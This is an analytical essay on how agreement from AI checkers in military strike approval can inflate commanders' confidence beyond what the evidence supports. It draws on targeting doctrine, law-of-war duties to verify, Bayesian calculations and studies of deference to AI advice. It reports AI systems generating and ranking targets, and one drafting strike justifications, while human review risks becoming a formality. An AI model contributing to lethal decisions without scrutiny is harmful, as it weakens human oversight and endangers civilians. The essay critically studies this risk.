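# When an AI Second Opinion Inflates Human Confidence in Lethal Decisions

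## How a strike is approved and where an AI check fits

An AI second opinion, or AI check, is an AI system's judgement on a question that a person has also judged or is about to judge. Armed forces can use one when deciding whether a person or building is a lawful target. Suppose an analyst studies satellite images and intercepted calls and concludes that a building is a militia headquarters. An AI model, the checker, reviews the same evidence and agrees. The commander who has to approve the strike was fairly sure before and is now surer. That added confidence is justified only if the checker agrees with correct judgements more often than with mistaken ones.

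### The steps of a deliberate strike

The outline of the American procedure is public. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) separates deliberate targeting, in which planners schedule attacks on targets they already know about, from dynamic targeting, which deals with targets found too late to include in the plan. Some of the steps below can happen at the same time.

A deliberate strike starts when a military command or an intelligence agency nominates a building as a target. Analysts open an electronic folder for the intelligence, planning and legal material on it. They then have to work out what the building does for the enemy, which is usually the hardest step. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* warns that analysts mostly cannot observe a target's function directly, and that conclusions about it can involve "speculation and much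 deductive and inductive reasoning". For example, analysts may have to infer that a building is a headquarters from an image that shows only a roof, a wall and some parked cars.

Vetting is an optional second look at that inference by the wider intelligence community. The Joint Chiefs of Staff reserve it for targets with a high risk of mischaracterisation or a possible civilian use. They write that it "should not be a universal requirement", because vetting every target would leave too few analysts for the risky cases. A commander can still attack if the vetters express doubt; their reply is meant to make the uncertainty clear. An AI check would probably fit most naturally here, since a model could look at every target for very little money.

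The next step is validation. A board or similar body, advised by military lawyers, confirms that the target fits the commander's guidance and that an attack would comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement (the military's own orders on when it may use force). Staff also keep a no-strike list of protected places such as hospitals, schools and embassies, but the list helps only if somebody has found the place and entered it correctly.

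Once planners have matched a weapon to the target, trained analysts estimate the collateral damage, meaning the harm the strike would cause to civilians and civilian property. This estimate informs a further legal judgement about whether the expected harm would be excessive for the military advantage. It does much less to test whether the target was correctly identified. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) revises the first of the method's five basic questions to make clear that positive identification is not primarily the damage analyst's job. So if a building identified as a headquarters is really a clinic, a careful estimate of the damage to the houses next door may never reveal the mistake.

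The commander then approves, rejects or changes the list of targets. If the expected civilian harm exceeds a set level, the decision goes to the Secretary of Defense or the President. Staff condense each folder into a short brief for this stage, so the person deciding may be reading a summary of the evidence. In a summary, the AI check's agreement appears as one line, without showing what the checker looked at.

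After approval and before release, the force has to confirm that the target is still at the location in the file, that it still matters and that the identification holds. According to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, about the February 2026 bombing of a school in Minab, human reviewers would have looked over the targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. Many people can therefore handle a file, but not all of them check again what the building is.

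### When there is less time

Dynamic targeting compresses the same work into six steps (find, fix, track, target, engage and assess), usually within the current 24-hour period. The "target" step covers validation, legal restrictions and the damage estimate. If the aircraft that spots a target can also attack it, the Joint Chiefs of Staff allow for a "much abbreviated coordination and approval process".

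Time-sensitive targets, which are fleeting or dangerous enough to need an immediate response, shorten it further. Staffs prepare by making as many decisions as they can in advance and giving lower headquarters the authority to act. Commanders may also accept more risk to civilians, as in the Joint Chiefs' example of an attack on weapons of mass destruction during a major campaign. A building that analysts identify late can be a dynamic target too, so this applies to more than moving vehicles.

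An AI check that takes seconds is most attractive in these cases, but these are also the cases where people have the least time to find out why it agreed.

Cuts in staff can have a similar effect. *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) reported that the Pentagon's centre for preventing civilian casualties went from 40 people to nine during 2025 while developing an AI assistant to speed up its assessments. That leaves far fewer reviewers to work with the assistant, although *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (Rose and Allam, 2026) found that some of the wider civilian-protection programme may come back.

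### Proposing a target and checking one

An AI system that proposes targets searches a mass of data for candidates, while one that checks targets takes a judgement somebody has already made, or is about to make, and gives its own answer to the same question. Finding things worth attacking and catching mistakes are different skills, and a system that is good at one isn't necessarily good at the other. An article in Just Security, an online journal of law and security, argues that developers train targeting systems mainly on the signatures of threats, and that protective emblems such as the red cross seem to be missing from the training data or treated as background noise. A model trained this way might be very good at finding rocket launchers but poor at noticing a clinic.

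People and AI systems can then come in different orders.

In the **human first, then AI** arrangement, as in the opening example, the analyst forms a view and then takes the checker's agreement as confirmation. A lot depends on whether the checker has been given the analyst's conclusion. If it hasn't, its reading is blind and can't simply echo the analyst's. It also helps if the analyst writes down a level of confidence before seeing the checker's answer, because otherwise nobody can tell how far the agreement moved it.

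When the AI goes first, the model proposes targets and a person checks them. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, describes the US military's Maven Smart System as generating and ranking lists of targets for officers to review, and quotes Nilza Amaral of the think tank Chatham House, who worries that approval could become "a mere formality". Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, put the output at roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the campaign, or one every 86 seconds. Many officers can work in parallel, so that figure isn't the time spent reviewing each target. But an officer's approval is a second opinion only if the officer has looked at the evidence. Witnesses at a congressional hearing covered by Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, said human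 approval may not be enough to secure control.

Several AI models may process a possible target before a human reviews it. One might detect a building, another classify it, and another rank it or write the summary. The officer then gets a package whose parts all agree. Accounts differ on what the language model Claude did inside Maven. Defense One (2026) cites the journalist Shashank Joshi's view that Claude made no targeting recommendations directly but helped coordinate other AI models. Air Force Times carried a report that Claude ranked targets and drafted legal justifications for the strikes. If the second account is right, the same model contributed both to the case for a strike and to the material for reviewing it. On either account, an officer would find it hard to tell whether several models had examined the evidence separately or had passed a single examination from one to the next.

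Real procedures can mix these orders. A model might propose a building as a target, an analyst might accept it, and the same model might then "check" the analyst's decision. It would look as if the model had given two opinions in favour and the analyst one, but the model's second opinion would only repeat its first.

### The duties to verify and to resolve doubt

Confidence matters legally because the right to attack depends partly on what the attacker can reasonably believe. The main treaty text is Additional Protocol I of 1977, which supplements the Geneva Conventions. Article 52 limits attacks to military objectives. A building qualifies only if its nature, location, purpose or use contributes effectively to military action, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances. Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack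 to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is not civilian. Queguiner, reviewing the precautions attackers must take, treats Article 57 as the primary source and stresses that the word "feasible" limits the duty.

Under Article 50, a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian. Article 52 has a narrower rule for objects. When in doubt, the attacker must presume that a place normally put to civilian use, like a house or a school, is not contributing to military action. That presumption does not cover an ambiguous compound with no normal civilian use, though the duty to verify still applies.

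The United States is not a party to the Protocol. The Defense Department's 2015 Law of War Manual flatly denied that the law presumes civilian status in cases of doubt, but the department reversed this position in July 2023. The legal scholar Michael Schmitt explains in Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023) that commanders must now presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. Commanders may still attack with "some doubt" if they act in good faith and take feasible precautions to verify the target. Caroline Krass, then the department's General Counsel, wrote in Articles of War's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual* (2023) that the law does not stop commanders from "acting at the speed of relevance". Schmitt approves of the change and argues that the drafters of the Protocol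 never meant every doubt to rule out an attack.

Militaries have used several formulas for how much doubt about a target is acceptable. Articles of War lists "reasonable certainty" from a US rules-of-engagement card for Iraq, "near certainty" for US counterterrorism strikes, and "substantial doubt" in the British manual. In an international tribunal's 2003 *Galić* judgment, the test was whether it was reasonable to believe, in the attacker's circumstances and with the attacker's information, that the target was a combatant. None of these formulas specifies a percentage. Schmitt and Schauss (2019) argue in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* that looking for one fixed threshold is a mistake. On Schmitt's account, the acceptable uncertainty rises with the target's value and falls as misidentification would put civilians at greater risk.

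That is a fair description of how commanders have to think, but it makes much depend on how sure a particular commander feels, and an AI check that agrees changes that feeling. The check can also be recorded as one of the feasible precautions. If its agreement carries no information, the commander has taken a precaution that verified nothing and has lost a doubt that might have saved the building. An article on the Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law, argues that where AI supports targeting, the duty to verify must extend to the accuracy and reliability of the AI system. This is a proposal about how to read the law, but the reasonableness test seems to support it, since it is hard to see how a commander could reasonably rely on a checker's agreement if nobody had measured how often it agrees with mistakes.

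### Overconfidence and confidence inflation

Calibration is the match between the confidence people state and the share of their judgements that prove correct. Suppose an analyst calls a hundred buildings military, each with 90% confidence. If the analyst is well calibrated, about ninety of them are military. If only seventy are, the analyst is overconfident.

Confidence inflation is a rise in confidence larger than the information in an AI checker's agreement warrants. It describes a change in confidence, so it can occur without overconfidence. For example, a cautious commander might be 60% sure in cases where such judgements prove right 80% of the time. The checker agrees, and the commander's confidence rises to 75% even though the agreement carries no information. All fifteen points are inflation, yet the commander is still less confident than the record would justify. Overconfidence can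 also occur without inflation, as when another commander is 95% sure in the same sort of case before any AI check has run.

Overconfidence and inflation also take different evidence to detect. Investigators can detect overconfidence only if they know what the buildings really were, which a force may never learn after a strike. For inflation, they need the commander's confidence before and after the check and the checker's record on cases with known answers. A military could collect the evidence for inflation in an exercise, before anyone relied on the checker in a war.

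Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output, or its lack of output, instead of searching for evidence oneself. For example, an analyst might stop looking for signs of a school because the checker raised no alarm. Kane and Chaudhry expect language models to make the problem worse because their articulate recommendations and precise coordinates invite deference. Unlike automation bias, confidence inflation can occur even when people examine all the evidence. An officer can read the whole file carefully and still come away too sure because the model agreed.

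## How much an agreeing check should raise confidence

To say that an officer is too sure, we need to know how sure the officer should be. We can calculate this with Bayes' rule, the standard rule in probability for revising a belief given new evidence. For a single AI check, the calculation needs three inputs: how often the officer is right in cases of this kind, how often the checker agrees when the officer is right (its true agreement rate), and how often it agrees when the officer is wrong (its false agreement rate).

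### One analyst and one checker

Suppose an analyst has judged 100 buildings to be military and is right about 70 of them. A checker with a true agreement rate of 80% and a false agreement rate of 20% reviews all 100. It agrees with 56 of the 70 correct judgements and 6 of the 30 mistakes. The analyst is therefore right in 56 of the 62 cases where the checker agrees, or about 90%. So a commander who starts out 70% confident in a judgement and learns that this checker agreed can reasonably raise that confidence to about 90%.

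If the checker's false agreement rate is 60% instead and nothing else changes, it still agrees with 56 correct judgements, but also with 18 mistakes. The analyst is then right in 56 of the 74 cases where the checker agrees, or about 76%. The commander would see the same line in the brief with either checker, but it should raise confidence by only about six points with this one, compared with twenty with the first.

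Odds make the sum quicker and show what drives it. The odds on a judgement are the chance that it is right divided by the chance that it is wrong, so 70% is 70/30, or about 2.33. After the first checker agrees, the odds are 56/6. Those two numbers came from multiplying 70 by 0.8 and 30 by 0.2, so the new odds are 70/30 multiplied by 0.8/0.2. In general:

odds after agreement = odds before × (true agreement rate ÷ false agreement rate)

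The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio of agreement. For the first checker it is 4, so agreement raises the odds from 2.33 before the check to 2.33 × 4 = 9.33. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives the probability, 9.33/10.33, or about 90%. For the second checker the ratio is 1.33. Doctors use the same rule for diagnostic tests, multiplying the odds of disease before the test by the test's likelihood ratio to get the odds afterwards (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016, *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*).

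Disagreement works the same way, but the ratio is the share of correct judgements the checker rejects divided by the share of wrong ones it rejects. The first checker rejects 14 correct judgements and 24 wrong ones, so when it disagrees, the analyst is right in 14 cases out of 38, or about 37%. The second rejects 14 correct judgements and 12 wrong ones, so the analyst is right in 14 cases out of 26, or about 54%.

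| Checker | True agreement | False agreement | Likelihood ratio of agreement | Confidence after agreement | Confidence after disagreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 80% | 20% | 4 | 90% | 37% |
| Second | 80% | 60% | 1.33 | 76% | 54% |
| Coin toss | 50% | 50% | 1 | 70% | 70% |
| Always agrees | 100% | 100% | 1 | 70% | never happens |

A checker that always agrees has a perfect true agreement rate, but its agreement is worthless because it agrees with wrong judgements too. A checker that agreed with 40% of correct judgements and 10% of wrong ones would have a ratio of 4. Its agreement should raise confidence exactly as much as agreement from a checker that agrees more often but has the same ratio.

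The starting figure has to be the analyst's actual record. Suppose an overconfident analyst states 90% confidence but has a record of 70%. Applying a ratio of 4 to the 70% record gives 90%, which is what the evidence supports. If the commander applies it to the stated 90% instead, the result is 97%.

### Why agreement and disagreement have to balance

The first checker agrees in 62% of cases, which raises confidence to 90%, and disagrees in the other 38%, which lowers it to 37%. The average, weighted by how often each result occurs, is 70%, the same as the commander's starting confidence. The average must stay at 70% because the agreements and disagreements together cover the same 100 buildings, 70 of which are military.

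Textbooks call this the law of total expectation. In *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky concludes from it that nobody can plan a test that will, on average, make them more confident. His example comes from Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and in 1631 described how their accusers reasoned. The accusers took a wicked life as proof that a woman was a witch, and they took a virtuous life as proof too, since witches pretend to be good. How she had lived could not be evidence of witchcraft if either answer counted as proof.

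A staff can do a milder version of this with an AI check. Suppose the commander becomes more confident whenever the checker agrees, but when it disagrees, someone blames a bad image or a software fault and the commander's confidence doesn't change. Over a hundred targets, the commander's average confidence rises even though the number of military buildings among them is the same. Agreement should raise the commander's confidence only if disagreement would have lowered it.

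The balance also gives a force a way to limit the value of an agreement before it knows the truth about any single building. Suppose the log shows that the checker agreed with 95 of the analyst's 100 judgements. Even if all five objections were correct, the analyst would be right in at most 70 of the remaining 95 cases, about 74%. However good the model is, a checker that objects that rarely can't justify more than a four-point rise on average. (This does assume that the 70% figure is sound.)

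### Why the checker's overall accuracy is not enough

Vendors and developers tend to advertise a single accuracy figure. *Bayes' theorem, the ROC diagram and reference values*, a guide to laboratory diagnosis, defines this figure as the share of all results that are true, and marks the word "accuracy" as deprecated. The figure can't replace the two agreement rates, because very different pairs of rates can produce the same figure.

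On a yes-or-no question, the checker is right when it agrees with a correct judgement or rejects a wrong one. The first checker above does this for 56 + 24 = 80 buildings, so it is 80% accurate. Another checker might agree with 68 of the 70 correct judgements and 18 of the 30 mistakes, which also makes it 80% accurate, since it is right about 68 + 12 = 80 buildings. But when this second checker agrees, the analyst is right in only 68 of 86 cases, or 79%, compared with 90% for the first. Its objections are rare but very informative, since the analyst is right in just 2 of the 14 cases it rejects. A commander who wants agreement to be reassuring should prefer the first checker, while one who wants objections to be dependable might prefer the second.

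How much an agreeing check should raise confidence depends largely on error correlation, the degree to which two judges are wrong on the same cases. Suppose an analyst and a checker are each right 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, they are both right on about 49 of 100 buildings and both wrong on about 9, so they are right 84% of the time when they agree. If each is still right 70% of the time but their errors have a correlation of 0.6, they are both right on about 62 buildings and both wrong on about 22, so they are right only 74% of the time when they agree.

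For the same reason, a checker's error rate on all civilian buildings can be misleading. The false agreement rate covers only the civilian buildings that the analyst has already mistaken for military ones. These are likely to be confusing buildings, such as those with trucks in the yard or an old intelligence report in the file. A model could mislabel 20% of all civilian buildings but 60% of the ones that fooled the analyst. The error rate its developer reported would then match the first checker in the table, although the commander would be relying on the second.

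### Separate rates for "military" and "civilian", and for different places

A checker's agreement can be informative when an analyst judges a building to be civilian, but nearly useless when the analyst judges it to be military. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* describes a real medical test that is positive for 98% of people with the disease but negative for only 16% of people without it, so the other 84% of people without it also test positive. A checker could have the same rates, with "positive" meaning "military", and be used to check an analyst whose "military" and "civilian" judgements are each right 70% of the time.

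When the analyst says "military" and the checker agrees, the ratio is 98/84, or about 1.17, and confidence rises from 70% to 73%. When both say "civilian", the ratio is 16/2, or 8, and confidence rises to about 95%. If a tester pooled equal numbers of the two kinds of judgement, the combined rates would give about 76% for both, and the tester would miss that the checker adds almost nothing to "military" judgements, the ones that might lead to a strike.

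The base rate, meaning the share of buildings in an area that really are military, affects how much confidence the analyst's judgement deserves before any check. Suppose the analyst labels 70% of military buildings and 30% of civilian ones as military. Where half the buildings are military, a "military" judgement is right 70% of the time. Where only one in ten is military, the same analyst's "military" judgement is right about 21% of the time. Agreement from a checker with a ratio of 4 raises the first figure to about 90%, but the second to only about 51%.

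The second is that the checker's rates can change with the mix of cases. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* treats a test's basic rates as stable "for all intents and purposes", but notes that they can vary in practice. Usher-Smith and colleagues think the variation is widespread and large enough to affect care. They reason that most conditions lie on a continuum and tests go wrong mainly near the cut-off, so performance depends on how many cases are borderline. In one of their examples, an exercise test for heart disease had a likelihood ratio of 3.8 among patients with higher blood pressure and 17.0 among those with lower blood pressure.

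They also give a hypothetical case that applies easily to targeting. A doctor reads two reports on a test for bacterial infection. In the first, researchers compared hospital patients known to be infected with patients from an orthopaedic clinic, and the test was right for 97% of each group. In the second, they tried it on the general population, and it caught 72% of infections and cleared 92% of uninfected people. If one patient in ten is infected, a positive result means a 78% chance of infection by the first report's figures and 50% by the second's. A military that tests its checker on obvious missile sites and obvious farmhouses will get accuracy figures like those in the first report. The case for separate rates seems strong to me even without data from targeting, since the buildings that need a second opinion are mostly borderline.

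### Several checkers

A staff that finds one AI check helpful might ask for five. If the checkers' errors are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply, so five agreeing checkers with a ratio of 4 each would have a joint ratio of 1,024 and would raise the commander's confidence from 70% to 99.96%.

The classic statement of this optimism is the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If voters judge independently and each has the same better-than-even chance of being right, the probability that the majority is right rises toward 100% as voters are added. Five voters who are each right 70% of the time produce a correct majority 84% of the time. With fourteen, the figure is about 94%, according to *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026), which adds that the size of the majority matters a good deal. When the fourteen split eight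 to six, the majority is right only 84.5% of the time, the same as when two such voters agree and nobody else votes. A brief that reports only that "most models agreed" omits the vote split, which the commander needs to judge how likely the majority is to be right.

The weak point is the assumption that the checks are independent. *Jury Theorems* (2021), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, warns that votes aren't necessarily statistically independent just because the voters didn't influence each other. A secret ballot stops voters from copying each other, but they may still have heard the same witness or learned the same methods. Similarly, five AI models that don't communicate will still tend to be wrong together if they are all given the same out-of-date report.

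The effect of dependence between voters varies with its kind. When voters are moderately correlated, some versions of the theorem still hold, and a larger group does better than a smaller one. *A Model of Jury Decisions Where All Jurors Have the Same Evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2002) proves that shared evidence sets a stricter limit. As the jury grows, the probability of a correct majority approaches, but does not exceed, the probability that the evidence isn't misleading. In the paper's example, the wind blows an innocent person's hair onto a crime scene, and even jurors who interpret the hair as well as anyone could will probably be wrong. Similarly, if the file on a building points the wrong way in one case out of ten, no number of models reading that file will get past 90% accuracy. The version published in 2004 adds that a standard of proof may be impossible to meet with a jury of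 any size. A commander who needs "near certainty" could be in the same position, and would have to find new evidence instead of more readers.

### The effective number of opinions

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, asked how many independent sources a group of dependent ones is worth. In the simplest case, n experts each estimate some quantity. Their errors have the same variance v, and the errors of any two experts have the same correlation r. The variance of the average estimate is then v(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. If m experts were fully independent, the variance of their average would be v/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of opinions:

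m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Five experts are worth five independent experts when the correlation between them, r, is 0, but only one when r is 1. At a correlation of 0.6, five are worth 5/3.4, or about 1.5, and ten are worth about 1.6. The number can never exceed 1/r, which here is 1.67, so the first two or three experts provide most of what the group can offer. Clemen and Winkler called such upper limits "remarkably low". Morrison and Schmittlein (1991), in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?*, concluded that another correlated expert usually adds "very little".

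High correlations are common among human experts. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* (Broomell and Budescu, 2009) describes a study in which thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine used the same five pieces of information to forecast how many pages the magazine would sell. Their forecasts had an average correlation of 0.60, which by the formula makes them equivalent to about 1.6 independent forecasts. Other researchers found correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine. AI models can be just as alike. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found that a panel of nine was equivalent to about two independent judges.

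A rough way to turn the effective number into confidence is to raise the single checker's ratio to that power. Five checkers, each with a ratio of 4 and with a correlation of 0.6, then have a joint ratio of about 4 to the power 1.47, or 7.7, so their unanimous agreement raises the commander's confidence from 70% to 95%. One checker alone would raise it to 90%, so the other four add five points. A commander who treated all five as independent would reach 99.96%.

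*Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) sets out a fuller model of correlated votes, the beta-binomial. In this model, each case has its own hidden probability that a checker will agree, which is high for some buildings and low for others but the same for every checker. For the five checkers here, the model gives a joint ratio of 7.9 and a confidence of 95%, almost the same as the shortcut.

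### Where the formula breaks down

The close match depends on the correlation being the same whether the analyst is right or wrong. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, allow it to differ between good and bad cases. They show that unanimous approval can be weaker evidence when votes are more correlated on bad cases. The average correlations they measured for AI models from different families were close, about 0.58 and 0.60, but individual pairs varied.

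In an invented example, the five checkers keep their 80% and 20% rates, but the correlation between them is 0.2 when the analyst is right and 0.9 when the analyst is wrong. In the beta-binomial model, all five agree with 46% of correct judgements and 17% of mistakes. The joint ratio is only 2.8, so unanimous agreement justifies 87% confidence, less than the 90% justified by one checker alone. If four agreed and one dissented, 97% would be justified, because the checkers nearly always give the same answer when the analyst is wrong, so a single dissent suggests that the analyst is right. The shortcut of using the average correlation, 0.55, would have put confidence after unanimous agreement at 95%.

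A single average can also hide which checkers fail together. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) note in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* that the effective number doesn't predict how often a majority will be right. They found that when errors are concentrated in a small group of AI judges, the measured correlation can fall even as majority decisions get worse. A force that watched only the average might think its panel had improved.

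The number also depends on what is measured. The formula was built for numerical estimates, but an AI check often gives a yes or a no. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) calculated effective sizes for one set of 32 models in several ways and got results from about two to about six and a half. The correlation also has to be between errors. Forecasts like those of the *Time* managers can resemble each other partly because they all track the truth, and two judges who were always right would agree perfectly without having any shared errors to make either of them redundant.

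For these reasons, the effective number is better for discounting a claim that five models agreed than for calculating exactly how confident a commander should be. A force with enough cases with known answers can skip the formula and treat the whole panel as a single checker. The force measures how often all five models agree with correct judgements and how often all five agree with wrong ones, then divides the first rate by the second.

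## How people's confidence responds to agreement

People usually become more confident in a view when they learn that others share it, as Koriat, Adiv and Schwarz (2016) note in a review of earlier experiments. This can be reasonable, because agreement is often evidence that a view is correct. To find out whether people respond to that evidence or only to the agreement, researchers have to control how much evidence the agreement provides. Some experiments simulate drone strikes, but most of this research uses ordinary subjects such as food, the economy and film trivia. Participants still face a small version of the commander's problem, because they have to decide how much weight to give someone else's opinion.

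### Opinions chosen because they agree

Yaniv, Choshen-Hillel and Milyavsky (2009), in *Spurious Consensus and Opinion Revision*, asked people to estimate the calories in various foods. Participants gave an estimate and a confidence rating, saw three other people's estimates, and could then revise their own. On half the trials, the three estimates were drawn at random from a pool of 100. On the other half, they came from those in the pool closest to the participant's own. Participants could see on the screen which kind they were getting, and they earned a bonus for accurate answers. The Overcoming Bias blog post *Echo Chamber Confidence* quotes these details.

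Estimates chosen because they are close to a person's own guess carry very little information about the food. Suppose someone guesses 400 calories for a cup of yogurt that has 150. A pool of 100 guesses probably contains three near 400, so this person will see agreement, just as someone who guessed 150 would. Three random guesses would be more likely to reveal the mistake.

Participants were more accurate after seeing random estimates but more confident after seeing selected ones. In the passages that Overcoming Bias quotes, only the selected estimates raised people's confidence. Participants also bet on their final answers more often after seeing selected estimates, 58% of the time compared with 42% after random ones. In a conference abstract with the same title, Yaniv, Choshen-Hillel and Milyavsky (2008) wrote that participants knew on each trial how the sampling worked.

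A military staff could recreate the selected trials by accident. An officer might ask a model the same question several times in different words and attach the most supportive answer to the file. Or a unit might try three models and keep the one that "works best", meaning the one that most often agrees with its analysts. Either way, the commander would see agreement that would probably have appeared whatever the building was.

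### Several voices with one source

Agreement can also be weak evidence because everyone is repeating the same source. *The Illusion of Consensus* (Yousif, Aboody and Keil, 2019) reports five experiments, with 240 people each, on how people respond to this kind of agreement. In the first, participants read invented news articles about whether Japan's economy would keep improving. One group read four optimistic articles, each citing a different expert, and one pessimistic article. A second group read the same mix, but all four optimistic articles cited the same expert. A third group read only one article on each side. Everyone then rated, from 0 to 100, how much they agreed that the economy would improve.

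The group with four experts gave ratings 15 points higher than the third group, and the group with one expert cited four times gave ratings 13 points higher. The two-point difference between them was not statistically significant. Participants who later identified every source correctly showed the same pattern, so poor memory doesn't explain it.

Participants could reasonably have treated four journalists' choice of the same expert as a kind of recommendation, since journalists check experts before quoting them. Yousif and colleagues therefore replaced the articles with essays by students, who lacked the expertise to check anything, and gave every group the same six facts. Confidence rose 12 points with separate sources and 11 with a shared one. The researchers concede that participants might still have assumed that the students all picked the shared source because it was the most persuasive.

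In the fourth experiment, the researchers first asked participants whether they would find articles with separate sources or articles with a shared source more believable. Half chose separate sources, a third saw no difference and 16% chose the shared source. Even among those who chose separate sources, four articles with a shared source raised ratings by 14 points, compared with 20 for four articles with separate sources. That gap was not statistically significant either, but the comparison included only about 80 people, so participants may have discounted the shared source a little. They probably did not discount it enough, because quoting one expert four times adds little to quoting the expert once.

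People were much better at discounting repeated sources when the articles were about whether a bear had appeared on a school campus. Four articles citing different witnesses raised ratings by 23 points, but four citing the same witness raised them by only 4. Yousif and colleagues suggest that the illusion is strongest for things that are relatively hard to know. When every article cites the same witness, it is obvious that only one person saw the bear, but people have to infer answers about an economy, and each new article can feel like another inference.

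Target files contain both kinds of claim. "There is a rocket launcher in the yard" is like the claim about the bear, and a commander would probably ask who saw it. "This building is a headquarters" is usually an inference, like the forecast about the economy, so people may be worst at noticing when five assessments of it rest on one old report.

### When the advisers are AI systems

Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, studied 348 people who received advice from AI systems. Each participant judged 50 cases on one of three questions: whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to see a partner again. For each case, they answered and rated their confidence from 0 to 6, then did both again after reading the advice.

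Each adviser was a simple decision tree that was right on exactly 70% of the cases, and the language model GPT-4o wrote the explanations. Participants were right about 64% of the time before seeing any advice. The table gives the average change in confidence for panels of three and five.

| How the panel split | Income | Reoffending | Dating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All three agreed | +0.51 | +0.40 | +0.40 |
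| Two against one | −0.21 | −0.23 | −0.22 |
| All five agreed | +0.43 | +0.34 | +0.49 |
| Four against one | +0.22 | +0.01 | +0.15 |
| Three against two | −0.62 | −0.41 | −0.14 |

Unanimous panels raised people's confidence on all three tasks. Tsuchiya and Baba conclude that even a single dissenter can make people more cautious, and in a panel of three, one dissenter lowered confidence on every task. But in a panel of five, one dissenter mostly kept confidence from rising, and none of the changes in that case was statistically significant.

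Unanimity also made people more likely to abandon correct answers. When all three advisers were wrong, participants who had started with the right answer kept it only 21% of the time on income, 42% on reoffending and 32% on dating. When one adviser dissented from the wrong majority, they kept it 60%, 75% and 65% of the time. But people had reason to give unanimous panels more weight, because such panels were right more often than the participants were. Participants were also more willing to follow a unanimous panel when it was right and they were wrong.

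These participants were checking their own judgements, whereas a commander often reads an analyst's judgement along with a checker's opinion of it. The closest experiment is probably the one in Penn State's *AI disagreement may shake patient trust in doctors*, in which 135 American adults had a short online therapy session with "Dr. Alex", a chatbot playing a human doctor, who recommended a common form of talking therapy. They could then get a second opinion from an AI assistant, which either agreed or disagreed. Agreement made patients more confident in the recommendation, while disagreement made them feel that the medical question was more uncertain and that the doctor was lazier. Both effects appeared only among patients who found Dr. Alex human-like. The experiment measured trust, so it doesn't show whether the patients were overconfident, but it suggests that a second opinion can change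 how people see the first adviser as well as the question.

### Confidence in wrong answers

In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) recruited 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, a constructed language. Each question had two possible answers. Participants stated a probability, saw the answer from the language model GPT-4, and revised their probability. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes and gave a final probability. GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions, and participants knew it was usually but not always right.

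After the research, participants were more confident in GPT-4's answers, even when those answers were wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so they did learn something. But their final answers were right only 74% of the time, about as often as if they had accepted everything GPT-4 told them. A second group also received research questions that GPT-4 had written to help people check its answers, and they did no better, at 73%.

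Evidence can mislead anyone in a single case, so one confident mistake proves little. Over many cases, however, a check shouldn't raise people's average confidence in their wrong judgements, and an informative check should lower it. For example, the earlier checker that objects to 24 of the analyst's 30 mistakes should lower average confidence in those mistakes from 70% to about 48%. A check that carries no information should leave it at 70%.

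By this standard, the participants' research inflated their confidence. This conclusion is uncertain mainly because GPT-4 got only twelve questions wrong, and those may have been unusually hard to research. Still, participants' explanations make inflation plausible. Several treated a failure to find anything against GPT-4's answer as support for it. One, who had found nothing that specifically disputed a wrong answer, wrote, "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct." Failing to find a contradiction is good evidence only if the search would probably have found one. An officer has the same problem when they spend ten minutes looking for signs of a clinic in a file that wouldn't show them.

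*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants answered questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that their AI model almost always got wrong. In one experiment, people without AI declined to answer 44% of the time, while those who could consult the AI declined 3% of the time. In another experiment, people who were automatically shown the AI's answer declined 1% of the time, compared with 35% for people without AI.

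In the experiment that measured confidence, people without AI rated their confidence at 29.6 out of 100 on average and were right 28% of the time, so their confidence roughly matched their accuracy. With AI available, average confidence was 75.9 and accuracy was 10%. Paying people ten cents for each right answer and charging them ten cents for each wrong one narrowed the gap only slightly, with confidence at 73.5 and accuracy at 17%.

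This experiment doesn't directly test agreement, because participants didn't record an answer before consulting the AI. It also doesn't prove that they were careless. Many had probably found AI systems reliable on other questions, and nobody told them that these questions were chosen to make the AI fail. Marcoccia and colleagues say that nobody has tested whether the willingness to say "I don't know" would fall as far with an AI that is usually right. Participants with money at stake consulted the AI less and got more answers right, which suggests that people could have been more sceptical.

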